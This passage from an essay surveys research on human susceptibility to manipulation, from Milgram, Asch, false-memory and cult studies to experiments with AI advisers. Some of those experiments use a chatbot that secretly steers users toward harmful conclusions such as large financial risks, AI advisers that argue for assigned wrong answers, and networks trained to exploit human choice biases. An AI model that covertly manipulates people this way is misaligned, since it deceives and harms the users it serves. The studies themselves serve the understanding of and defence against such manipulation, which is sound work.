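If a participant thought the learner was acting, he had no reason to think the switch did harm, so his obedience is poor evidence of how far pressure can push people. Gina Perry, who worked on the comparison of the 23 versions, has collected evidence that many participants had such doubts. According to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded straight after the experiments found that most of the obedient participants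 justified themselves by saying they hadn't believed the learner was really being harmed.

Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who didn't. Chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result. But participants reported their beliefs afterwards, when those who had gone up to 450 volts had a strong motive to say they knew the shocks were fake, and those who had refused had a motive to say they thought the shocks were real. Reported belief could therefore be correlated with refusal even if belief hadn't affected what participants did.

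Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reject Perry's interpretation in Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They write that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief, and ask why people would have become so distressed over shocks they knew were fake. They also count 20 more or less faithful replications around the world. In one, participants followed orders to make hurtful comments until a job applicant failed a test.

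Gizmodo's *How many people really went through with the Milgram experiment* reports that Milgram thought three quarters of his participants believed the set-up, while Perry puts the figure at about half. To estimate how much the doubts could matter, suppose that every doubter in the baseline version obeyed, which is the assumption least favourable to Milgram. If three quarters of participants believed, doubters account for 25 percentage points of the 62.5% who obeyed. The remaining 37.5 points are believers, so half of the believers obeyed. If only half of participants believed, at least a quarter of the believers obeyed. The number of people who gave in against their own conscience may well be much smaller than the textbooks suggest, but it isn't close to zero.

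Recordings also cast doubt on whether obedient participants were committed to the experiment. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of 136 sessions by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy. Every shock was supposed to follow a fixed routine of question, answer and announcement. Participants who went to 450 volts broke this routine in 48.4% of cases, most often by reading the next question aloud while the learner was screaming. Those who eventually refused had broken it in 30.6% of cases before they stopped. Part of this gap may arise because rule-breaking increased as the learner's protests grew louder, and people who stopped early did not hear the loudest ones.

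A participant who reads the questions over the learner's screams may just be trying to finish the session, without being convinced that science requires it. Kaposi and Sumeghy suspect that the experimenter's silence about the broken rules put participants under a kind of coercive control. If so, coercion partly explains Milgram's obedience rates, and a manipulator working by telephone, without a laboratory or a man in a grey coat, could not expect to match them.

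### What hypnosis adds to an order

Trust in the experimenter complicates the evidence on hypnosis too. A Hacker News reader discussing poisoned models compared a backdoor to stage hypnosis, in which a word makes the volunteer dance. In studies published in 1939 and 1952, hypnotised people reached for a venomous snake and threw acid at an assistant. When Rowland, who ran the 1939 study, asked 42 people who weren't hypnotised to pick up the snake, all but one refused to go near it. Hypnosis seemed to compel people to act against their own interests and those of others.

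In *Social control in the psychological experiment* (1965), Orne and Evans repeated the procedure in Sydney with better control groups. They asked students to pick up one of the most venomous snakes in Australia, take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with bare fingers, and throw the acid in an assistant's face. An invisible sheet of glass protected the students from the snake. Students who took out the coin touched real acid but washed it off at once, and the experimenters secretly replaced the acid with a coloured liquid before the throwing task.

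Five of six hypnotised students attempted all three tasks. The sixth became so upset at the sight of a harmless lizard that the experiment could not go on. Orne and Evans also tested six students who were pretending to be hypnotised, and all six attempted all three tasks. The hypnotist did not know who was pretending, so he put the same pressure on everyone.

Because the pretenders did everything the hypnotist asked while wide awake, these tasks couldn't show whether hypnosis can compel people. Nearly all the students who complied said they had felt safe because responsible scientists would not let anyone get hurt. Some thought the snake's venom had been removed, and one thought the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. When Orne and Evans informally asked their colleagues to do the same things, all of them refused even to take the coin out of the acid.

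A better test would need an act that participants believe is truly harmful. Orne and Evans doubted that an experimenter could find one, because participants assume that whatever he asks for must be acceptable. Orne's earlier review of experimental and criminal cases, *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis* (1962), found the reports contradictory. This literature does not prove that a hypnotist can make someone harm others, or that no hypnotist can.

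People differ greatly in how they respond to hypnosis. The hypnotised students in Sydney had hallucinated and shown complete amnesia on command in at least two screening sessions, while the pretenders hadn't responded at all. Yet the two groups behaved almost alike in the snake and acid tasks. The experimenter's manner made more difference. When he treated six people who were awake as if he expected them to comply, five did both acid tasks. When he conveyed to another six that he expected them to refuse, only one took the coin or threw the acid.

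These groups are tiny, and the experimenters admit that they pressed some of them harder than they had intended. Six out of six students complying is compatible with as many as 39% of such students refusing. The results are good evidence against one argument that hypnosis can compel people, but they are a weak basis for estimating how many people would do something dangerous.

### A unanimous group and a quarter who never gave in

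In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had all named the same wrong line. Participants could see the right answer for themselves. On average, the 123 participants followed the actors in 36.8% of the trials in which the actors were wrong, though other summaries of Asch's work give a figure closer to 32%. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, an article on how psychologists recount such studies, reports that about 75% of participants conformed at least once, so about 25% never did.

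That quarter is far too large to be luck. The actors gave a wrong answer 12 times. If everybody had a 32% chance of following them each time, the share who never did so would be

0.68^12 ≈ 1%.

The actual share was about 25 times as high. Some lines were easier than others, which widens the gap, because varying the chance of conforming from trial to trial around the same average would leave even fewer people who never conformed. So either people differed a great deal from the start, or the trials influenced each other. Someone who has contradicted the group twice may feel committed to doing so, and someone who has gone along with it may be embarrassed to stop. A person could then end up in the quarter who never conformed partly because of how the first few trials went.

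Asch's result is stronger evidence than the phishing data that some people hold out under repeated pressure, because all of his participants heard the group and had to answer. But the pressure was milder than in Milgram's experiments and lasted only minutes.

Many of those who gave in probably didn't believe what they were saying. *Socially Shared Feelings of Imminent Recall*, summarizing Asch's findings, notes that conformity fell when participants could write their answer down instead of saying it aloud. Conformity also fell sharply when the group wasn't unanimous. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* reports that participants disagreed with a unanimous group two thirds of the time, and with a large but not unanimous majority 95% of the time. The two rebels in Milgram's experiment had a similar effect. An attacker using group pressure therefore has to keep every dissenter away, which is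 easier in a private chat full of fake accounts than in an office.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern, each of whom sat with five actors. The students followed the group in 33% of the trials in which it was wrong, almost exactly as in the 1950s. When each correct answer earned them a Swiss franc, the figure dropped to 25%. The choice of lines made a bigger difference than the money, as the share of unpaid students who gave the group's answer ranged from 10% to 47% depending on the trial. Intelligence and self-esteem had no clear effect, and openness was the only one of the big five personality traits linked to conformity.

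The students also answered political questions after hearing the group's answers. When the group wanted to give trade unions more power, 72% of the students supported the idea, compared with 29% when the group opposed it. The average difference over five such questions was 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader treat as a conformity rate close to the 33% for the lines. But the two figures measure different things, because the 38 points are the difference between students pushed one way and students pushed the other, with no comparison group that heard no answers. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved about 19% of the students.

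The questions were fairly general, and many students had probably never thought about how much power an employers' association should have. Even so, 28% opposed giving unions more power after four people in a row had supported it. Some of them may have felt strongly about it, and others may like to disagree. Franzen and Mader point out that the results might differ for opinions closer to people's identity.

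### Memories of things that never happened

People can say that the wrong line is the right one without believing it. Researchers who implant false memories try to make people believe something false about their own lives. They typically ask a student's parents about real childhood events, add an invented one, and interview the student about all of them several times, as if the parents had described each one.

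In 2017, Alan Scoboria and colleagues pooled 423 reports from earlier studies and scored them in the same way. According to the review *False memories in forensic psychology*, 22% of the reports were full false memories and another 8.5% were partial ones, so about 70% of the participants did not develop even a partial false memory.

Rates vary widely between studies, partly because researchers count different things. In their review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, Brewin and Andrews found that between 12% and 93% of participants, depending on the study, reported some recollection of the false event. The weighted average was 47%, which included vague or speculative recollections. The average for full false memories was 15%.

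Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) disputed the lower figure of 15% in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*. They argued that the true figure is higher, that these experiments use few interviews and put people under little pressure, and that false memories become more likely with each interview. They considered it dangerously misleading to treat 15% as an upper limit. In *False Memories and Free Speech*, Brewin and Andrews defended their figure by pointing to an early version of Scoboria's analysis, in which only 11% of cases fell into the strictest category.

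Both sides could be right about what they measured. The 15% is the share of people who had a full false memory after a handful of interviews, and it can't show how many would have one after 50. As with repeated phishing, the experiments end too early to show whether the rising share would level off.

The method also made a large difference. The recollection rate averaged 46.3% in studies where interviewers asked people to imagine the event in detail, and 26.8% where they didn't. In one experiment, students tried to remember putting a toy slime into a teacher's desk. Showing them a real class photograph from that time, which contained no evidence of the prank, raised the share who "remembered" it from 46% to 78%.

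According to *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter interviewed 60 students three times, about a week apart, and told some of them that they had committed a theft or an assault as young teenagers and had come into contact with the police. The interviewers used methods known to produce false confessions, including social pressure, long silences and supposedly incontrovertible evidence. By the third interview, 70% of the students accused of a crime reported rich false memories of it.

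With roughly 30 students in that condition, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. A larger problem is that researchers disagree about what to count. Brewin and Andrews list the same experiment at 93% in their review because they count any recollection at all. Other psychologists have argued that 70% is too high, because many of those students had come to believe they had committed the crime and were speculating about how it must have happened, without remembering it. The distinction between belief and memory is important for a theory of memory, but it would matter less to a dishonest interrogator, who may need only a signed confession.

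More recently, Aileen Oeberst and colleagues compared weak and strong suggestion. *Unringing the bell*, a paper about how to debrief people after such experiments, describes their procedure. With weak suggestion, interviewers built rapport with participants and told them that their parents had described the event. With strong suggestion, they also used guided imagery, praised any detail participants offered and encouraged them to try harder. At the end, Oeberst and colleagues tried to undo the damage by explaining that memories can come from photographs or relatives' stories, and that people reconstruct memories each time they recall them. If such an explanation can undo an implanted memory, that memory would be less useful to a manipulator, who would have to keep the target from hearing the explanation.

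### A weekend with the Moonies and years in a prison camp

Three interviews are a short campaign, and parents who supposedly confirm a story are an unusually credible source. Religious recruitment lasts longer and involves a greater commitment. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, whose members are better known as Moonies, when many people were accusing it of brainwashing its recruits. Barker (2011) recalls living in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and interviewing randomly selected members, usually for eight hours or more.

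According to The Spectator's 1984 review of Eileen Barker's *The Making of a Moonie*, members of the Unification Church never left a guest alone and gave them constant flattering attention. Of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. In a summary quoted in Wikipedia's article on the book, which also counts people who only visited a centre, fewer than one in 200 remained after two years. If everyone who stayed had first attended a workshop, these figures imply that at most about one visitor in eight attended one.

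A separate study of the church's 21-day programme, *Psychological induction into the large-group*, had a similar result. After the first two days, 71% of the guests dropped out, and 9% of the original group eventually joined. So even among those who chose to stay, fewer than one in three became members. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who left later.

These figures are evidence against the idea that the church had an irresistible technique, but they don't show that 96% of people would have resisted a determined effort to recruit them personally. Some guests were probably bored by the lectures and others had a job to go back to, and neither reason is much evidence that they could resist manipulation. On the other hand, guests had volunteered for the workshop, so a random sample of the public would probably have joined even less often. Joining was also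 a large commitment, so getting one guest in 25 to give up an ordinary life for at least two years is a remarkable result for a weekend of talks. That rate would be enough for a recruiter who could keep finding new guests.

American soldiers captured in the Korean War spent up to three years in camps, and 43% of them died there, according to the Korean War Legacy Project's *A Barrier to Armistice*. Much of what happened in the camps was coercion, but the captors also wanted to change what the prisoners thought. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed men after their release, described how the captors separated prisoners from their leaders, held back letters from home, encouraged informers, and made prisoners attend lectures and discuss them in groups.

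How many people hold out depends on what counts as giving in. In *Broken Soldiers*, Lech (2000) recounts how the North Koreans brutalised thousands of prisoners into speaking and writing in favour of communism. But only 21 Americans, about half of one per cent, refused to go home when the fighting was over, while more than 4,000 returned. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed Westerners after their release from Chinese prisons and likewise found that few remained converted.

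Even the 21 may not all have been converts. Lech also describes how harshly some returning prisoners were treated in their own country, and a man who had informed on others had reason to fear going back whatever he thought of communism. We also can't know how the prisoners who died would have chosen. If those who refused to cooperate got less food or worse treatment, they would have died at a higher rate, and the share of men who gave in would be higher among the survivors than among everyone captured.

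## Who resists, and whether resistance can be taught

Someone who resists one manipulator may also resist the next, or may have resisted the first only by luck. The difference matters to an attacker with a single target and to anyone who hopes to train people to resist.

### One refusal or a habit of refusing

If one attempt to persuade someone leaves their stated opinion unchanged, a researcher can't tell why. Suppose Anna reads an argument for a higher fuel tax, and her rating of the idea stays at 40 out of 100. She may be hard to persuade about anything, or only about taxes, or this may have been a poor argument for someone who drives to work. The argument may also have raised her rating by eight points while a bad mood lowered it by eight.

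Trying the same people twice helps, because the first attempt partly sorts them if they differ in susceptibility. Let m be the average chance of giving in and V the variance of that chance, which measures how far people spread around the average. The share of first-time resisters who also resist a second, independent attempt is then

(1 − m) + V/(1 − m).

If each person gives in 40% of the time, 60% of those who resisted once will resist again. If half the people give in 10% of the time and the other half 70%, the average is still 40%, but V, the variance in people's rates, is 0.09, and 75% of those who resisted once will resist again. A researcher could use the gap between 60% and 75% to work out how much people differ.

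If the same half of a group resists two attempts at persuasion, that would not show that the difference lies in their character. If both attempts are about fuel tax, for example, the people who resist may be the ones who drive. A good test would vary the topic and the persuader, and include some conversations without persuasion to measure how much opinions drift. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns, is a partial test because it follows the same people through four weeks of conversations with an AI model. But each participant kept the same model and topic throughout, so someone whose opinion never changed may have had settled views on climate change and no general resistance to persuasion.

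In the 1950s, psychologists thought they had found a general trait of persuasibility. In *Personality and Persuasibility* (1959), Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and colleagues reported that people who changed their minds on one topic were somewhat more likely to do so on unrelated ones. More recent work by the political scientist Alexander Coppock seems to suggest the opposite. He and two colleagues ran 59 experiments on political advertising and found small effects that hardly depended on the message, the sender or the receiver. In his later book *Persuasion in Parallel*, he argues that when Democrats and Republicans see the same information, both shift their views towards it by similar amounts.

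Both findings could be right, since Coppock compares the average shifts of groups. His results suggest that an attacker can't find easy targets just by looking up how people vote, but they are much weaker evidence about how much one Republican differs from another.

### An adviser who is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people several chances to resist the same adviser on questions with known answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half the size it will have on day 10. (The answer is day 9.)

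Participants then discussed five of the questions by text, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser who had to argue for an assigned answer whether or not it was true. Depending on the group, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four chats. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each chat.

The table gives the share of people who adopted the adviser's answer in that fifth chat. The first two experiments used a question the participant was unsure about. The third used the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser could succeed only by talking people into a mistake.

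| Experiment and adviser | Average confidence beforehand | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4.5 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another participant | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

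With feedback, a bad record greatly reduced the adviser's influence. Without feedback, it had no detectable effect, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

The 61% in the first row needs a baseline, because people who are barely sure of an answer often change it anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, though they calculated this from the confidence ratings and had no control group. Even 40% would be surprisingly high here, because when an adviser has been wrong four times out of four on two-option questions, his disagreement ought to make people surer of their own answer. Participants rated the adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still followed his advice.

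In the second experiment, 35 participants had the adviser that was never right. In the first four chats it contradicted each of them twice, on answers that they had got right and felt very sure about, and it failed to change their minds about 47% of the time. At least 17 of the 35 must therefore have held out at least once, but only about four did in the fifth chat. So at least 13 people gave in to an adviser they had already resisted, mainly because the question was now one they were unsure about. They had rejected a false claim from the adviser without concluding that it was unreliable. In about half of these last chats the adviser happened to be right, but the participants couldn't know that.

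In the fourth experiment, participants ended up with the AI's answer in 83% of all chats with it, and with a human adviser's answer in 65% of all chats with a human. The AI had this lead from the first disagreement, before it had a track record. A perfect record also helped the AI far more than it helped the humans. But the human advisers were other participants with no preparation, and they may have explained even correct answers badly. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. This was therefore a much easier contest for an AI than the one against champion debaters. Nearly all the participants advised by the AI guessed that it was an AI, and this didn't stop them from following it.

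Confident people were harder to persuade, especially when they were right. Across the experiments, the estimated chance that a model would talk someone out of a correct answer fell from 82% to 60% as the person's confidence rose from 50% to 90%. For wrong answers, it fell only from 83% to 77%. True answers had this advantage only in conversation. When the AI displayed an answer without reasons, false answers were as persuasive as true ones. Confidence is also a poor guide to when to stand firm, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

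### What a questionnaire can predict

If resistance were a stable trait, a good questionnaire should identify the people who have it. The existing scales measure rather different things. The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which psychologists developed for police interviews, tests whether someone accepts misleading questions about a short story and changes their answers after criticism. On gullibility scales, people rate how easily others trick them, which assumes they notice when they have been tricked. The Susceptibility to Persuasion scale covers ten characteristics, including a person's attitude to advertising and how much they think before acting.

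Jones and colleagues gave this last scale to participants in their first three experiments. It predicted little within any single experiment. When the three were combined, the adviser's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for participants who scored one standard deviation higher. Someone more susceptible than about 84% of people would have given in roughly 74 times out of 100, compared with 70 for an average person. In the third experiment, learning that the adviser had always been wrong lowered its success rate from 48% to 21%. An attacker would gain more by keeping a target from checking the advice than by choosing a target with a high score.

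Most of the scale's predictive power came from need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it gave in about 3.9 percentage points less often. After correction for the number of traits tested, that result narrowly missed significance (P = 0.054), but the matching result for changes in confidence remained significant. An effect of this size is plausible, since checking a fluent argument for mistakes takes effort that some people don't mind making.

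People who said they knew more physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were not detectably better at resisting the adviser. In probability, they gave in slightly more often. However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and most participants were psychology students. A professional physicist might be much harder to mislead about physics than a student who liked the subject at school.

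### The case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier would probably not be impressed by an adviser's 89%, because he thinks people are far less gullible than most of us suppose. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that they compare a claim with what they already believe and consider whether its source is competent and well-meaning. Propaganda and advertising therefore achieve little unless they match what people were already inclined to think. He also points out that people seldom act on the wild rumours they claim to believe. In 2016 many Americans told pollsters that a child abuse ring was operating out of a Washington pizzeria, but only one man went there with a rifle to free the supposed victims.

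The experiments with advisers support part of Mercier's argument, because people who were right and confident were the hardest to move. The results without feedback are harder for him to explain, since a source that was always wrong lost none of its influence. But he could reasonably reply that participants did no better than chance on their own, getting 49% of the questions right, so even a vigilant person could sensibly defer to anyone who seemed informed, including a machine that usually knows more physics. Participants also earned nothing for a correct answer.

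Mercier's view is harder to defend when an attacker understands these checks and prepares for them. A hospital employee who applied them to the fake vacation notice would probably have been reassured. The checks protect people well against a stranger making an odd claim, but badly against someone who imitates a familiar source and makes an ordinary claim. The poor record of mass propaganda is evidence about the first case. The investment frauds are examples of the second, and their victims acted on what they believed.

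### The price of saying no

People can resist a deception without seeing through it, most simply by ending contact. Anyone can hang up without knowing what is wrong with the caller's story, and a fraud that needs six weeks of friendship fails if the target stops replying on the second day. But people who always end contact early will also hang up on genuine calls from their bank and lose some real friends.

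Checking with another source is easier and often takes only a few minutes, but it works only if the attacker doesn't control that source. Calling the number in a suspicious email may reach the fraudster's colleague, while calling the number on the back of a bank card reaches the bank. A person who keeps the matter secret can't consult the most useful source, a friend with no stake in it.

People who adopt a fixed rule, such as never sending money to anyone they haven't met, make their decision before anyone is pressing them, so it doesn't depend on how moving the story is. The rule will sometimes block a genuine request, and it covers only the situations they thought of when making it. In the investment frauds, victims believe they are paying into their own trading accounts, so they may not notice that the rule applies.

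Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends a more radical policy in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He describes reading eccentric books about ancient history and finding each author convincing, then finding the rebuttals equally convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in fields he knew little about, he couldn't judge who was right by how convinced he felt. In those fields, he thinks it reasonable to disregard an argument he can't refute and keep believing what most experts believe.

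Ignoring clever arguments is a good defence against a chatbot that produces 37 factual claims in 15 minutes, since nobody can check them at that speed. It offers little protection against a phishing email, which contains no argument to ignore. Alexander also acknowledges that a person who ignores every clever argument will ignore the correct ones too. If everyone did this, a scientist with a surprising discovery could convince nobody.

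The data from Jones and colleagues allow a rough estimate of that cost. In first chats where an AI adviser disagreed with them, people accepted 82% of true answers and 60% of false ones. Suppose half of such contrary advice is true. People who respond like these participants will end up with the right answer 61% of the time (0.5 × 82% + 0.5 × 40%), while someone who refuses all of it will be right 50% of the time. So even these rather credulous participants would do better than a person who never listens. More generally, if q is the share of contrary advice that is true, b the benefit of accepting a true answer and h the harm from accepting a false one, listening pays as long as

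0.82·q·b > 0.60·(1 − q)·h.

If true advice does as much good as false advice does harm, refusing all advice is better only when less than about 42% of it is true. If false advice does ten times as much harm as true advice does good, refusing is better unless at least 88% of the advice is true. Refusing everything therefore makes sense for a few dangerous requests, such as transferring one's savings, but is a poor policy otherwise.

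### Lessons and warnings

A better solution would be to teach people to reject false claims while still accepting true ones. The best-known attempt is inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961. It exposes people to a weakened form of an argument, along with a rebuttal, to prepare them for the full version. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis which estimated that inoculation and advance warnings increase resistance by 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. If so, the average person with such preparation would be more resistant than about 64% to 67% of people without it. That is a useful gain for little effort, but many people could still be persuaded.

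More recent versions teach people to recognise tactics instead of particular arguments. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes a campaign that showed 90-second videos about scapegoating, false dilemmas and emotional language to about 5.4 million YouTube users, at about five cents per view. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content.

To resist manipulation, people need more than the ability to recognise a tactic. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants in which inoculation helped people tell good information from bad without making them distrust everything. But it cites five other studies in which people learned to spot emotional manipulation and got no better at judging what was true, unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and videos, so the findings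 may not apply to chatbots, which can mix manipulation with a lot of genuine help.

Tests with chatbots have only begun. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two preregistered studies that support the claim in its title. Komissarov argues that students have to be fooled by an AI themselves, while little is at stake, because being told about its mistakes is not enough. He bases this on older research and informal observations from his own courses, and says nobody has tested it for AI.

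People can be warned at the moment of contact without taking a course. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which a total of 1,767 people saw British political ads. Each person saw some ads that suited their personality and some that didn't, and rated how persuasive each ad was on a five-point scale. Before half of the matching ads, a pop-up warned them that the text seemed to be written in a style tailored to appeal to them.

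Matching ads scored between 0.15 and 0.21 points higher than the others, and the pop-up lowered the matching ads' scores by 0.03 to 0.06. Carrella and colleagues treat this as practically no effect. Their standard was generous, because it would have counted a reduction of up to 0.126 points as negligible, which is more than half of the advantage in every study. On average across the three results, the pop-up removed about a quarter of the advantage. The paper's title is still accurate, and a quarter is not much. Perhaps people saw no reason to mark an ad down, since a text can suit someone's taste and also be true. Some may also have taken the warning as a recommendation.

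Smith and colleagues gave people a much better reason for suspicion. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot secretly tried to lead them to a harmful conclusion, such as that they should take large financial risks. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and these participants could click to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

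The labels cut the average shift in people's beliefs towards the chatbot's aim from 15.3 points out of 100 to 3.3. This is a large effect, far larger than that of the lessons for hospital staff who clicked on phishing links. But the researchers had chosen topics on which earlier participants had moved a lot, so there was more influence to prevent than usual.

Individual shifts varied almost as much with the labels (a standard deviation of 22.6 points) as without them (25.0). If the shifts followed a bell curve, about 23% of people who saw the labels still moved more than 20 points towards the harmful belief, compared with about 43% of those who didn't. Some of these shifts will reflect careless answers. But the labels probably failed to protect a fair number of people, and others may have been swayed but avoided admitting it after reading on the screen that the chatbot was manipulative.

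Knowing about the manipulation didn't make people fight it. Participants who saw the labels sent 1,927 messages. About 40% of these went along with the conversation, fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives, and about 1% asked for a source or proof. People who went along more often tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, although they may have gone along because they found the chatbot convincing. The labels lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's intentions more than their willingness to act on its advice. Similarly, the participants who rated an adviser 2.5 out of 7 had followed its advice anyway.

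The result is hard to apply because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. The experiment therefore can't show whether the labels made people more discerning or just more suspicious. To find out, researchers would have to put some mistaken labels on an honest chatbot and see how much good advice people then rejected.

The other gap is that the labels came from the chatbot itself, which had to write down its tactic before each reply for the interface to display. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed with each other only moderately, and a language model agreed with them barely more often than chance. A fraudster would not display the chatbot's tactics, so this defence needs a detector that doesn't exist yet.

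## Whether there is an upper limit on what words can do to a person

Training and warnings make manipulation less likely to work, but that doesn't show what a persuader far better than anyone alive could do to a person determined to resist. Some people who worry about advanced AI think it could talk anyone into anything, while others think no amount of intelligence can make words that powerful. A short proof shows that there is a limit on what words can do to an ideally rational listener.

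### A bound for a rational listener

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts out 30% sure of guilt and convicts if she is at least 50% sure. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result truthfully. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

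If the prosecutor settles the matter beyond doubt every time, the judge convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. He gets more convictions with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. Among 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

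No investigation can get him more than 60%, because a rational person's possible beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the belief she started with. If she expected the evidence to make her surer on average, she should already be surer now. Let μ be her starting belief, t the belief she needs before she acts, and A the chance that she acts. Her belief is at least t when she acts and at least zero when she doesn't, so the average is at least A·t. Since the average equals μ,

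A ≤ μ/t.

For the judge, this is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. A man might think there is a one in a thousand chance that he should give a certain stranger his savings, and be willing to do it only if he were 99% sure. The stranger's chance of persuading him is then at most 0.001/0.99, or about 0.1%.

Persistence doesn't raise this limit. Repeated attempts caught nearly everybody in the earlier calculation because it assumed that the target learns nothing from failed attempts, but a rational target takes all the earlier arguments into account. Even if the stranger can keep adding evidence and stop as soon as the man is 99% sure, the probability the man ends up with must still average one in a thousand across all the possible outcomes.

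The limit on mistakes is even stricter. If the man's starting belief was accurate, he is wrong at most once in every hundred times he acts, so the stranger can trick him in only about one case in 100,000. The judge convicts on much weaker evidence and is wrong in 30 cases out of 100. She could protect the innocent by demanding stronger evidence. Robertson extends the example to a judge who suffers more from convicting an innocent person than she gains from a correct verdict. If she suffers twice as much, Robertson's payoffs imply that she must be 75% sure before convicting, and the prosecutor's highest possible conviction rate falls to 40%.

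### Why people lose this protection

The bound depends on the listener knowing how the persuader selects the evidence. Suppose the prosecutor secretly repeats his test up to ten times and reports only the first bad result. The test now incriminates 99.6% of the innocent as well as all of the guilty. A judge who still thinks a bad result means a 50% chance of guilt would convict almost everybody. If she suspected the trick, she would learn almost nothing from a bad result and would acquit. So a rational listener can cope even with a liar, as long as she correctly anticipates what a liar would say.

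Real listeners often misjudge how reliable a speaker is. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and language models, participants could hardly tell which partners were making false claims. In the experiments with an adviser who was always wrong, the adviser lost influence only if participants learned the correct answers.

An attacker can also choose a request with a high μ. A nurse may start out 99% sure that a notice about vacation policy is genuine. If she clicks whenever she is at least 90% sure, the formula gives a limit of 110%, which doesn't restrict the attacker. Investment fraudsters similarly replace one outrageous request with a series of plausible ones, such as answering a message or making a small trial deposit. A target who considered the whole campaign at once would still be protected by the 0.1%, but people usually judge each request as it comes.

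A low starting belief also doesn't protect a listener if it is mistaken. The bound holds on average over the situations she considers possible, and she may be wrong about how common they are. If a claim is true and the persuader can prove it, he will succeed every time, even if she thought it had one chance in a thousand. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuaders and listeners who start from different beliefs.

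Some influence doesn't work through beliefs. Kamenica (2019) separates persuasion, which provides information, from changing people's incentives or making an action easier. A bribe or a threat changes what the act is worth to the target, and so changes t. Many of Asch's participants named a line they could see was wrong, so group pressure can get people to act without the belief that would justify the act.

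But a persuader can achieve less when he doesn't know what his target believes. The prosecutor in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) is inexperienced and doesn't know the judge's initial belief. He can fail even when his guess is nearly right. If he designs a test for a judge who is 30% sure of guilt, but she is actually 29% sure, an incriminating result leaves her only 48.8% sure, so she never convicts. A cautious prosecutor would choose a more accurate test and accept fewer convictions. An attacker with a single target has the same problem, since he can't look up the target's μ or t.

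### Machines that learn how people choose

People's departures from the rational model would be of little use to an attacker if they were random. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, showed that a machine can learn to exploit some of them. They trained a neural network to imitate people doing a simple task. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer this imitation rather than real people, because the training took far more rounds than people could have played. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

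| Task | People the network learned from | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the adversary's square |
| Press a key for common symbols but not for rare ones | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, against 9.5 with symbols in random order |
| Invest money with a partner for ten rounds | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a partner who acted at random |

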